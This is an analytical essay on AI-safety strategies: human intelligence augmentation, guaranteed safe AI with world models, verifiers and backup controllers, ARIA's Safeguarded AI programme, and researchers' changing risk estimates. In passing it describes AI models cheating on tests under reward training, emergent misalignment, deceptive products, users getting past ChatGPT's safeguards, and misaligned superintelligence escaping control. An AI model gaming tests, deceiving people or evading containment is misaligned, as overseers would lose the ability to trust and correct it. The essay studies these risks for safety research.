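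Adult gene editing would use similar tools on the brains of living people so, if it worked, nobody would have to wait for children to grow up. Denecke and Korpan made the best-known proposal in 2023 and consulted several biologists with relevant doctorates. Many were sceptical, but none identified a step that definitely couldn't work. Their main doubts were about delivering the editing tools to the brain and making many edits in the same cell. Denecke and Korpan thought both problems were solvable, partly because other scientists need to deliver gene editors to the brain to treat Huntington's disease. One reader concluded that the experts had said it probably wouldn't work.

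Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction* who now works on augmentation, explains in his *FAQ* (2026) why adult brains are so difficult to change. The skull, the membranes around the brain and the blood-brain barrier keep out most drugs, cells and electrodes, and the immune system may attack whatever gets through. An adult brain has also pruned many of its connections, fixed others in place, and largely lost the developing brain's ability to compensate for small genetic changes.

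Researchers also have very little data on what would make an adult smarter. Geneticists can compare the genes and abilities of huge numbers of people, but a trial of a new brain treatment on one volunteer might take a year and yield a single data point. The volunteer might also do better on a second intelligence test just from practice. Scientists can test a treatment's safety in animals, but they have no good animal test of the kind of intelligence they want to increase.

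Brain-computer interfaces, which connect electrodes in the brain to a machine, have many of the same problems. Benson-Tilsen expects each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes could take several years of research, and a large gain in intelligence might need several such increases. He thinks whole brain emulation would work in principle but would take longer than genetic methods and be very dangerous.

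The methods that look most likely to work are therefore slow, and nobody knows whether the potentially fast ones would work at all.

### Whether enhanced researchers would arrive in time

Augmentation can prevent a catastrophe only if a halt lasts until the enhanced people are ready, they prove trustworthy, and they solve alignment or find another way out of the danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the halt has to come first. They write that augmentation could not save anyone from a superintelligence built in 2028 or 2032. Enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on alignment, and they would probably lose a race against AI companies.

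A child born today would need at least 20 years to become a useful researcher, and large-scale embryo engineering is still 15 to 30 years away, according to one estimate from 2025. Including the time the children need to grow up and do the research, the total is roughly 40 to 50 years. The draft treaty from MIRI's governance team allows for restrictions that last decades, but few international agreements have had to withstand so much commercial pressure for so long.

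Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AI capable of taking over the world arrived within 15 years, but he thinks people dismiss it too quickly. In his example, such AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived already. The chance of getting through 40 years without it is 0.95⁴⁰, or 12.9%, and the chance of getting through 50 years is 7.7%. Extra work on enhancement that made the world safe after 40 years instead of 50 would therefore reduce the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points. With a 10% chance each year, the reduction would still be about 1 point.

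These yearly chances are low compared with some recent forecasts. Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence, early 2028, implies a yearly chance of roughly 40%, which would make the benefit of finishing ten years sooner practically zero. But the argument doesn't need long timelines to be likely. Someone who gives the 5% rate a 10% probability, and otherwise expects AI very soon, should still value finishing ten years sooner at about half a percentage point.

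The same calculation shows how much augmentation depends on a halt. If governments agreed to a halt that had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 45% chance of lasting 40 years and a 36% chance of lasting 50. Finishing in 40 years instead of 50 would then raise the chance of finishing in time by about 8 percentage points, more than in either of Benson-Tilsen's examples.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that nobody should be confident that such AI will arrive within a decade or two. In his view, current systems got most of their abilities by copying what humans had already worked out, and have little of the flexible intelligence that produces new ideas. He doesn't expect AI to speed up the most important research much, because writing code isn't what holds that research back. Jurkovic drew nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's report on automated research at Anthropic, so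 this is now the weakest part of Benson-Tilsen's case.

His argument for starting before a halt is stronger. A pause only delays the danger unless someone uses it to find a lasting solution, and finding one a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. A reader of MIRI's 2024 update argued similarly about uploading, saying that if a halt is likely to be short or fragile, it would help to have trained researchers ready when it begins. Another reader replied that serious enhancement was many decades away and dangerous AI perhaps only a few years away, so campaigning for a pause was the better bet.

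Both readers could be right, because they were talking about different amounts of effort. Benson-Tilsen asks whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on regulation or the third working to speed up augmentation. The numbers are only illustrative, but if the augmentation field is anywhere near that small, a few more people could make a real difference to it without noticeably weakening the campaign for a halt.

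Some people who accept the 20-year objection would rather work on augmenting adults. Benson-Tilsen says he would too if he thought it would be faster, and would probably leave his current work to join an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects adult methods to take decades as well, because researchers would have to run many slow and expensive experiments one after another. He therefore concedes most of what the sceptical biologists said, and defends augmentation without claiming it can be quick.

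### Whether enhanced people could be trusted

Augmentation avoids the AI alignment problem only if enhanced people still have ordinary human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares think they would, as long as the enhancement was modest. They call humans "pre-aligned" because an enhanced researcher would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, and other people would have a fair chance of telling whether that researcher was kind. Defenders of the plan add that a kind person really does care about others, whereas a chatbot may give kind answers for reasons unrelated to kindness, and so might behave quite differently if it became much smarter.

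One critic argues that aligning enhanced humans would be harder than aligning AI. People have selfish drives, and clever people can scheme. Developers can read an AI's written reasoning, copy the system, restore an earlier version or retrain it until it behaves as intended, but nobody can do these things to a person. It would take about 20 years to find out how a change to the genome affected someone's character. The critic concludes that anyone who can't align an AI has no hope of aligning a generation of engineered humans.

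The disagreement is partly about which plan people have in mind. The critic imagines perhaps ten million babies a year who grow up far more intelligent than anyone alive and soon run the economy. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a team of researchers who start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in an institution designed to keep them honest. They agree that a power grab is a reasonable worry. But the critic's comparison assumes that being able to inspect and correct a mind matters more than starting with a good one, and anyone who thinks current methods of inspecting AI are poor has reason to doubt that.

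Yudkowsky and Soares's safeguard works much better with adults than with embryos. An organisation could choose adults with long records of decency and then enhance them, but an embryo has no past behaviour to judge. Genetic methods look more likely to work, but the organisers would have to raise the children and hope that enough of them turned out well. Selecting embryos for good character might not help much. Yudkowsky warned in 2023 that breeding people to be nicer than anyone has ever been would take them outside the range that human psychology evolved to handle, with strange results.

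The worry is most extreme for uploading, since a copied mind could run much faster than a biological one and keep improving itself. One reader of MIRI's update feared that even the nicest person might accidentally destroy humanity after millions of years of subjective time. Another thought much smarter minds would make far fewer mistakes, and suggested uploading many different people and enhancing them slowly so that none gained too much power over the others.

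Enhanced people might also choose to work for AI companies and bring the danger closer. Benson-Tilsen answers this in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, a November 2025 essay (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification). He argues that if making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, making them more intelligent probably would, since it would be a strange coincidence if the present level happened to be the safest. A pessimist could reasonably reply that lower intelligence would reduce the risk, because a world with fewer brilliant programmers would take longer to build superintelligence.

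His other argument is more convincing. Making an AI that causes a catastrophe is easier than making one that does good. Developers can learn to build powerful AI from failed attempts, until one of them kills everyone, but they have to work out how to make the first dangerous system safe before they build it. So extra intelligence should help safety more than it helps progress in AI. This favours augmentation most clearly under a halt, when enhanced people would have fewer chances to speed up AI.

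Benson-Tilsen also wants augmentation to be widely available, because a few enhanced people could use it to escape the rules everyone else lives by, while an enhanced majority would be better able to enforce those rules. Wide access would make a power grab by a small group less likely, but it would also bring the plan closer to what the critic fears, which is that society as a whole comes to depend on enhanced people.

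### Whether they would solve alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares think people at the present level of ability can't reliably tell a correct solution to alignment from one that merely sounds right, though they don't think alignment is impossible. They compare today's researchers to the alchemists, who were repeatedly convinced they knew how to make gold. In most sciences, researchers can recover from such mistakes because an experiment eventually exposes them, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence could leave no chance to try again.

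Pessimists who favor augmentation hope that enhanced researchers would notice when they were fooling themselves. They cite Einstein as evidence that such minds are possible, because he worked out general relativity from very little data, long before satellites could confirm it. But Einstein could publish the theory without endangering anyone, and scientists had time to test it before anything important depended on it. A single physicist's success is also weak evidence of how often people of that ability are wrong when they feel sure.

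A person can score very highly on intelligence tests and still be overconfident. Benson-Tilsen expects wisdom, philosophical insight and sanity to be even harder to increase than intelligence. This is another reason he wants to enhance large numbers of people, hoping that some will have these qualities by chance. The 2025 supplement describes researchers who have already become better judges of their own ideas. That is a much more specific result than a higher IQ, and none of the genetic methods targets it directly.

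Enhanced people could also help without solving alignment. Benson-Tilsen suggests they might find ways to prolong a ban on dangerous AI, improve how societies make decisions or develop the next generation of enhancement. If they made rapid progress in medicine and other sciences, people would have less reason to gamble on superintelligence. He expects this effect to be fairly small, since many people who build AI want money or status and would find another justification for building it.

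### Whether biology explains the rise

A biological breakthrough does not seem to have changed Yudkowsky's mind about augmentation. His 2008 objection was mainly about timing, so a breakthrough could have answered it, but he would be expected to mention one when he began to recommend augmentation. In his March 2023 interview, he cited no new finding and doubted that genetic engineering would be ready in time. MIRI's 2024 update also gives no biological reason for the new strategy.

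The reading list for biotech researchers on the book's site includes three pieces from 2022 and 2023: a proposal for a more efficient form of iterated selection, speculation about brain interfaces, and Denecke and Korpan's case for editing adult brains. None reports that someone has made a person or an animal smarter. According to the same page, there has been "little direct discussion" of how to enhance human intelligence.

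Pessimism about AI also led to at least one biological proposal. In a discussion of the podcast interview *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a commenter whose company works on gene editing recalled writing about adult enhancement at the end of 2023 because there probably wasn't enough time for slower methods. That was months after Yudkowsky's TIME article.

Gradual progress may still have helped. IVF clinics began using polygenic scores to select embryos, with the first resulting baby born in 2020, and researchers kept working on making eggs from stem cells. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that biotech researchers had told them of "promising near-term angles of attack". Those conversations may explain why they now ask for investment in biotechnology specifically. But Shulman had described iterated selection 14 years before the TIME article, and MIRI had publicised his work,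 so Yudkowsky already had access to the central idea for years.

Money is an even less likely explanation for the early statements, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund didn't hold its grant round for human intelligence amplification until 2026. Support from other pessimists is not strong independent evidence either. Benson-Tilsen gives "because Yudkowsky says so" as part of his reason for thinking that augmentation reduces the risk, although he also makes several arguments of his own.

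By 2023, Yudkowsky had changed his view of the alternatives to augmentation. In 2008 he thought that alignment research had a chance and that a halt was impossible, so waiting for smarter humans would have wasted time and left the field to less careful developers. He had since lost nearly all hope in the research and gained a little in a halt. A halt would remove his old objection, because augmentation would no longer have to progress faster than AI. He could therefore rank augmentation higher while still thinking it unlikely to work.

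The 2025 supplement fits this explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares think augmentation would be a good technology in any case, but they deny that it could save anyone while the race to superintelligence continues. Their bet on it therefore depends on governments stopping AI, not on the biology alone. A reader who thinks a halt is unachievable has little reason to rank augmentation as highly as they do, however quickly the biology improves.

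## What programme records show about guaranteed safe AI

Augmentation and a halt would both delay the use of very powerful AI, whereas guaranteed safe AI offered pessimists a way to get useful work out of it before anyone knew how to give it the right goals. The idea rose quickly between 2022 and 2024, and the British programme built on it changed direction at the end of 2025.

### How the guarantee works

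*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the model. It produces either a proof that the AI will always meet the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

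Developers normally rely on testing, which can find faults but can't show that none are left. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof covers every situation the world model allows, including those nobody thought to test.

Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, and people can read and understand that program. An untrusted AI can therefore do the searching, and the verifier can check its proof without any information about how the AI works or what it wants. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this the centre of their case in *Provably safe systems* (2023), arguing that a system cannot prove a false theorem, however intelligent it becomes. The main attraction for a pessimist is that the argument for safety still holds if the AI is misaligned.

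The world model has to allow for two kinds of ignorance. Engineers may know the odds of a cold evening from weather records, but nobody knows the odds of a new kind of cyberattack. Where the odds are unknown, the model gives a range of possibilities, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe in all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way because they doubt anyone could build a model of people that was both accurate and understandable.

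"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough that people can read it. A standard set of tests gets a 2. Only grades 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees.

### A power grid example

ARIA's programme considered electricity grids as an early demonstration. The example here is much simpler than a real grid, and its numbers are invented.

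Britain's grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz, which falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Suppose an AI corrects the frequency once a second by charging or discharging batteries. If x is the current deviation from 50 hertz, u is the AI's correction and w is the effect of changes in supply and demand, then:

next deviation = x + u + w

The world model consists of this equation and the assumption that w is never more than 0.2 hertz in either direction. The specification is that the deviation must never exceed 0.5 hertz.

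The verifier can prove this by checking only that whenever the deviation is 0.5 hertz or less, the AI's correction reduces it to 0.3 or less. Supply and demand can then add at most 0.2, so the deviation in the next second is at most 0.5, and the same reasoning applies to every second after that. A grid that starts within its limits will therefore stay within them. The AI could be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as its corrections meet this condition for every deviation between −0.5 and 0.5.

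Suppose a large power station fails and the frequency drops by 0.6 hertz in one second. Even if the grid started at exactly 50 hertz, it is now outside its limits. The proof is valid, but the assumption about w was false.

A bad specification can do as much damage as a bad model. If an AI balancing a power grid can disconnect customers, it might hold the frequency steady by cutting off a hospital whenever demand rises. The verifier would approve this because the specification covers only frequency.

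*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of ARIA's programme, gives an example of a broader specification. It requires a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. With a good definition of harm, this would usually protect the hospital. But a grid needs constant balancing, so doing nothing might cause a blackout that harmed the same patients. Their injuries would then not count against the AI, so a controller little better than none could pass. Designers could compare the AI with the existing human operators instead, but the proof wouldn't show that they needed to.

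Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of actually being safe. With one step per second and a one-in-a-million chance of error, that minimum is 92% for a day but only 7% for 30 days. The true probabilities could be much higher, but these minimums help explain why Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period and then verifying it again. Someone has to estimate ε from experience, so the guarantee still depends on the kind of evidence it was meant to improve on.

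Another protection is a simple backup controller. In one design that Dalrymple describes, the software must prove before each action that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the software can't find a proof in time, the backup takes over, relying on the proof from the previous step. Monitors can also check for signs that the model is wrong. On the grid, they could detect disturbances that grew over several days, but they couldn't prevent the sudden 0.6-hertz drop from breaking the limit, because the drop happens within a single step.

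### How the idea became prominent

The three components of guaranteed safe AI are old. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a problem-solving program from 1961 arguably had all of them, and they don't claim to have invented the combination. Software that comes with a proof that it behaves well dates from the 1990s.

Dalrymple, writing as davidad, set out an early version of the current plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in December 2022. It aimed to use AI to end the period in which someone might build a catastrophic system. The plan would work only if people could understand a world model accurate enough for that task and write down conditions that made human survival likely. Verification also had to become practical soon enough for leading developers to adopt it.

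Some of the mathematics came from agent foundations. The plan used infra-Bayesianism, the theory of agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong, to represent unknown odds. It also cited Garrabrant's work with Andrew Critch on defining boundaries as a reason for hope. MIRI had valued this research mainly for clearing up confusion, but it now had a possible engineering use.

Dalrymple thought the plan's assumptions were "quite plausible", and that if one failed, people would find out before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is valuable in a long-shot bet, but it is more true of some failures than others. Engineers would notice if they couldn't find a proof, though they might not notice that they had forgotten the hospital. One early reader made a related point, that any AI able to find a suitable plan would also put pressure on every weakness in the theorem.

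In April 2023 a group of outsiders wrote *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* because they thought there were too few public explanations of the plan. Tegmark and Omohundro's paper followed in September, and in November the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. ARIA published Dalrymple's programme thesis in February 2024. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* came out that May with 17 authors, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

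Progress in automated theorem proving had made one part of the idea more realistic. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that in 2020 an OpenAI system could prove 56.5% of the theorems in the Metamath database, and that two years later a system from Meta could prove 82.6%. Nobody had made comparable progress with world models or specifications. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described what he called a "toy example", in which software analysed a neural network trained to add numbers, rewrote what the network had learned as ordinary code, and proved that the code worked for all numbers.

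New backing explains the timing better. In the 2024 paper, Dalrymple, Tegmark and two co-authors thank the organisers of the Bletchley summit, where they recognised how similar their plans were, and call this "a key causal factor in this paper's creation". ARIA then put £59 million behind the programme, which gave the idea an institution and a staff. None of this counts against the idea, since ARIA exists to fund research that hasn't yet produced results. But a reader in 2024 had more evidence that important people took guaranteed safe AI seriously than that it would work.

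Tegmark and Omohundro called guaranteed safe AI the only path to AI that people could be sure of controlling. A larger group presented it as one part of a portfolio that also included testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA originally divided the programme into three technical areas. The first would produce languages and software for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second, Technical Area 2, would develop AI that could use those tools. The third would apply the results to real problems such as running a grid.

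In April 2025 ARIA invited teams to compete for Technical Area 2. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered up to five teams three and a half months of support to write detailed plans. One nonprofit would then receive £18 million to adapt leading AI models for four jobs: helping experts write world models, reasoning from those models, verifying safety, and training controllers. ARIA warned that it might choose nobody.

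ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications for the large award closed. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple published that November, explains why. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He now thought commercial models would soon have many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for. When he told colleagues that the programme would probably select no team, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the money to the tools and widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to verifying software, hardware and groups of AI agents.

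This order of events fits an explanation based on evidence. ARIA had already seen the possibility, since in its April call it asked applicants to predict how far general progress in AI would improve their results anyway. A shortage of good applicants might have contributed. In its first thesis, ARIA listed as an open question whether it could attract strong enough people to the UK for this work, and it has not said how good the early plans were. But if applicants had been the only problem, ARIA could have run the competition again or looked abroad instead of giving up the area.

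A few months later ARIA also redirected the applications work, making cybersecurity the new priority. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, existing projects could finish, but there would be no second round for physical systems. One of the existing projects had interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate.

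ARIA's reason was that fast progress had disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The programme had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to use AI than giving the public a general-purpose chatbot. But even excellent safeguards restrain only the AI that people choose to put behind them, so much of the danger remains if anyone can get hold of a dangerous system. This weakens the original bet more than the reason for cancelling Technical Area 2 did, because commercial models that could do that area's work would make safeguards easier to build.

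Cybersecurity suits formal methods because software already consists of exact instructions. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the internet instead of through dedicated wires. The idea had a good precedent in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had produced verified software that withstood determined attacks, including on a manned helicopter. The programme's leader, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive, so the choice may partly reflect her expertise as well as events.

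By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed Technical Area 2 as cancelled and invited teams to build security-critical software backed by machine-checked proofs. Each team must state what it assumes an attacker can do, and a separate team then attacks the finished system. The attacks are worthwhile even if every proof is correct, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

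### What the two theses promise

Nora Ammann became director in 2026 and published a new programme thesis that May.

| | First thesis, 2024 | Second thesis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | A "gatekeeper" that keeps an AI agent within proven limits | Open-source tools that AI agents use to produce verified software, designs and models |
| First demonstration | A controller or planning tool that outperforms existing operations, perhaps on a grid or in a supply chain | Verified software for cybersecurity, with physical systems to follow |
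| How it would reduce the danger from AI | Developers agree to use powerful AI only with quantitative guarantees | Society becomes harder to attack or disrupt |

The economic ambition has hardly changed, since the aim in both documents is to find uses worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The larger difference is in the last row. Dalrymple hoped to convince scientists that a guaranteed approach could make the risk from rogue AI acceptable within 15 years while delivering more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. In a simple game-theoretic model, competing developers could agree on the approach under those conditions, and none would gain by breaking the agreement.

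Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), says that a timely international consensus of this kind has become less likely. Dalrymple, who by then was much less worried about AI in general, said in a podcast interview that summer (The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*) that he no longer expected all the major players to adopt his method or an equivalent. In everything he did from 2022 to 2025, he had assumed they eventually would. He changed his mind partly because China was trying to build its own advanced chipmaking machines, which gave it a reason to keep racing.

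Dalrymple also thinks the method will come too late, because the danger it was meant to prevent is arriving sooner than he expected. In 2022 he estimated that the work would take five to ten years, finishing between 2027 and 2032, which critics thought absurdly optimistic. He now thinks the method needed to be ready by now. He says the programme is on schedule, with useful tools due at the end of 2027, but most of what it has funded so far is theory.

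The economic condition also looks fragile. Dalrymple now estimates that tasks suitable for the strictest form of containment, in which each problem has exactly one correct answer, produce 5% to 12% of GDP. That is a share of today's economy, whereas the first thesis required 5% of unrestricted AI's value. If the two shares are roughly comparable, the method would only just clear that threshold, and a developer would give up most of the potential profit.

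These changes make guaranteed safe AI look less like an alternative to politics than it may have seemed. Tegmark and Omohundro's version needs a global standard requiring powerful chips to run only programs that have a safety proof. Enforcing that would take some of the same control over chip factories and data centres as MIRI's draft treaty. MIRI's leaders became more hopeful about governments in 2023 and moved towards a bet that depends on them, while Dalrymple became less hopeful about governments and moved away from such a bet.

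The second thesis also leaves open how much the programme can rely on help from AI, which matters a great deal to pessimists. Ammann writes that the programme doesn't require blind trust in AI, but that the help it can get depends on how aligned and reliable AI systems are. She is unsure whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The first thesis had a similar weakness. The AI inside the container could be far more capable than people, but the assistants that helped write models and specifications were meant to be roughly human-level, so someone who expects alignment to fail could accept the container and still worry about the assistants.

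### Whether mathematics can describe the world

The most detailed criticism of the approach is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024). Dickson's basic objection is that a proof applies to symbols, while the danger is in the physical world. Engineers verified the Perseverance lander's software before it reached Mars, but they didn't prove that it would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

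Dickson argues that the most worrying threats are the hardest to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone would need to predict its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Modellers would also need measurements to start from. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

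One reader of the critique replied that nobody had proposed simulating whole bodies, and that a DNA-making machine could carry a proof that it will never produce certain known pathogens, which needs only a list of them and a reliable machine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does contain that proposal, but it also suggests an AI that would judge whether any given genetic sequence was acceptably safe, and another that would design ways to stabilise the climate with verified results. Dickson's objection is strong against these broader proposals but weak against the one for DNA-making machines.

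Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback on their paper, likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says that many papers on it "substantially over-claim". His view suggests that people disagree more about how much the method can do than about whether to use it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the complexity objection. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. This holds only for uncertainties the modellers know about. In the grid example, they would have had to suspect that w could reach 0.6.

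Their second answer is that if an AI is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But a defender's model has to cover every plan an attacker could use, and the attacker needs only one that works. The AI might also understand the world in a way people can't audit, and the guarantee depends on people being able to trust the model.

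The third answer is the best. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. That is a good reason to write models down, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong. A weak guarantee can be dangerous if officials take the word "proof" literally.

In 2026 Dalrymple defended a more limited use of world models. In his account, a model of the Earth has to support claims such as that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, but it doesn't have to forecast the weather in 15 years. For biological threats, he would verify that a robotic factory can make only protective masks, rather than try to prove that a genetic sequence is harmless. This avoids most of Dickson's problem by choosing easier things to prove. It also gives up much of the original promise, because an AI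 that nobody controls could still exist even if masks were plentiful. Even this plan would need thousands, or perhaps hundreds of thousands, of scientists to check the models.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. It might have a hidden fault or a deliberate back door, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all. The 2024 paper had argued that proofs would let rivals cooperate with very little trust. In the second thesis, Ammann partly accepts Dickson's point and says that how to show outsiders that a proof belongs to "the system in question, and not some other system" is an unsolved problem.

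### What machine-checked mathematics adds

In autumn 2026, AI systems produced some very large computer-checked proofs. Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with further computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

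A month earlier, Axiom Math had announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. The company's account, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), says that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, did the work in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

These results confirm an important part of the case for guaranteed safe AI, Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would soon find proofs too complex for people to create. The Riemann proof also shows that such a proof can be useful even if nobody reads all of it. A mathematician who wants to rely on it has to trust the checker and make sure the theorem proved is the Riemann hypothesis.

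Making sure of that is relatively easy in mathematics. The hypothesis fits on a page, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for generations. People have not agreed on what counts as harm, or on all the ways a power grid can fail. Someone also has to collect records to find out how often power stations break down, because this can't be proved mathematically.

Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, and argued that modelling and specification were harder. Both sides therefore expected something like the 2026 results, which do little to settle their disagreement. The results should change someone's view of the bet more if that person had doubted that proofs would become practical. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original plan had a 10% chance of getting good enough models and specifications, and that proofs had a 30% chance of becoming practical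 in time, for an overall chance of 3%. If proofs are now certain to be practical, the overall chance rises to 10%. Someone who had already put the chance of practical proofs at 90% would go only from 9% to 10%.

Even 100% would be too generous for physical systems. A true theorem may have a proof, but a neural network that controls a grid may be unsafe, or may be safe for reasons too complicated to prove. Ammann thinks direct proofs about such networks may be impractical. She prefers to have AI search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. One kind is a quantity that behaves like energy and keeps falling until the system settles. If a checker confirms that it always falls, nobody has to follow the network's behaviour in detail.

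The Axiom Math result is somewhat better evidence against another of Dickson's claims. Dickson doubted that adding huge numbers of expert-level AI workers would transform modelling, because human experts had already spent millions of hours on it. Axiom Math's agents took less than a month to turn 15,000 pages of human argument, errors included, into a form that a computer could check. Similar teams might translate engineering manuals and scientific papers into formal models much faster than people could, and expose contradictions between the sources. But a consistent model can still omit a component that fails, such as a power station.

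As proofs become easier to produce, people have to shift their attention to what the proofs assume. In the second thesis, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme funds research to help people write and question them. The tools are meant to point out unusual cases and hidden assumptions before anyone relies on the result. In the grid example, such a tool would be useful if it prompted people to consider what happens when a large power station fails, or whether the AI may disconnect a hospital, but someone who understood grids would still have to answer those questions.

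## What other pessimists and survey respondents concluded

Dalrymple designed ARIA's programme on the assumption that nobody could trust a very capable AI. By the time he left in April 2026, he no longer believed this. Five months later Paul Christiano, long one of the more hopeful people in AI safety, warned that humanity might soon lose control of AI.

These researchers are worth comparing because they all watched roughly the same AI systems appear. But the sample is not random. It consists of a few researchers who explained their reasoning publicly, and many of them have influenced each other. For example, Dalrymple learned one of his main concepts from John Wentworth, and Benson-Tilsen worked at MIRI for seven years. Their histories can show how people reason from shared evidence, but not how pessimists in general have changed their views.

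### Dalrymple's return to an earlier belief

Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution in mid-2026 that his p(doom) had been in the seventies in 2022 and was now below 5%. That January, he had put it at 5–8% in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), an interview by a French AI safety organiser who writes as Vals. Going from 75% to 5% multiplies the odds of survival by 57.

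He was partly returning to what he had believed as a child. At eight he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and for more than a decade he assumed that very intelligent machines would also be very wise. Around 2012 he wrote on LessWrong that he wasn't worried about AI, because certain good values were a "natural attractor" for minds. DeepMind's Go programs changed his mind. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and beat the version that had studied human play, so a machine could evidently become superb at strategy without picking up any human values. He looked in philosophy for a way to train AI to be wise, didn't find one, and turned to containing AI.

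Meanwhile he questioned each new language model to see whether it was becoming wise. He thought none was until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 impressed him. He considers the later Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps backwards and Claude Fable 5 a recovery. His reports of setbacks make his judgement slightly more credible, since someone who saw only what he hoped to see would probably have reported steady progress.

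Dalrymple thinks the human writing that models learn from contains enough about good conduct to put a model in the right "basin", meaning that if the model went on reflecting and improving itself, it would end up with good values. Later training that has a model judge its own answers against written principles should improve it, while training that rewards it only for passing tests teaches it to cheat. He thinks companies will correct the cheating because customers don't want a deceptive product.

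He also cites research on "emergent misalignment", in which models trained to write insecure code went on to praise Hitler. Dalrymple thinks this suggests that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale, so teaching a model one virtue should strengthen others. But the experiments showed bad behaviour spreading, and good behaviour may not spread as easily or hold up as well under pressure.

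These views depend on Dalrymple's belief in moral truth. He expects sufficiently reflective minds to agree about what is good, much as ancient Chinese and Babylonian mathematicians arrived at the same quadratic equation. In the January interview he based this on an unusual theory about minds in different possible worlds. These minds can't communicate, but each can work out which policy the others would choose, and he thinks they would settle on one that benefits them all. A reader called the theory "only a promissory note", partly because nobody has shown that such a policy would be good for the humans alive now.

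Dalrymple says this is where he and Yudkowsky really differ. By his account, Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could have any of millions of coherent sets of values, of which human values are just one. On Yudkowsky's view, a model that gives wise answers may have learned only what wise answers sound like, while on Dalrymple's, those answers may be a sign that the model is learning what is true.

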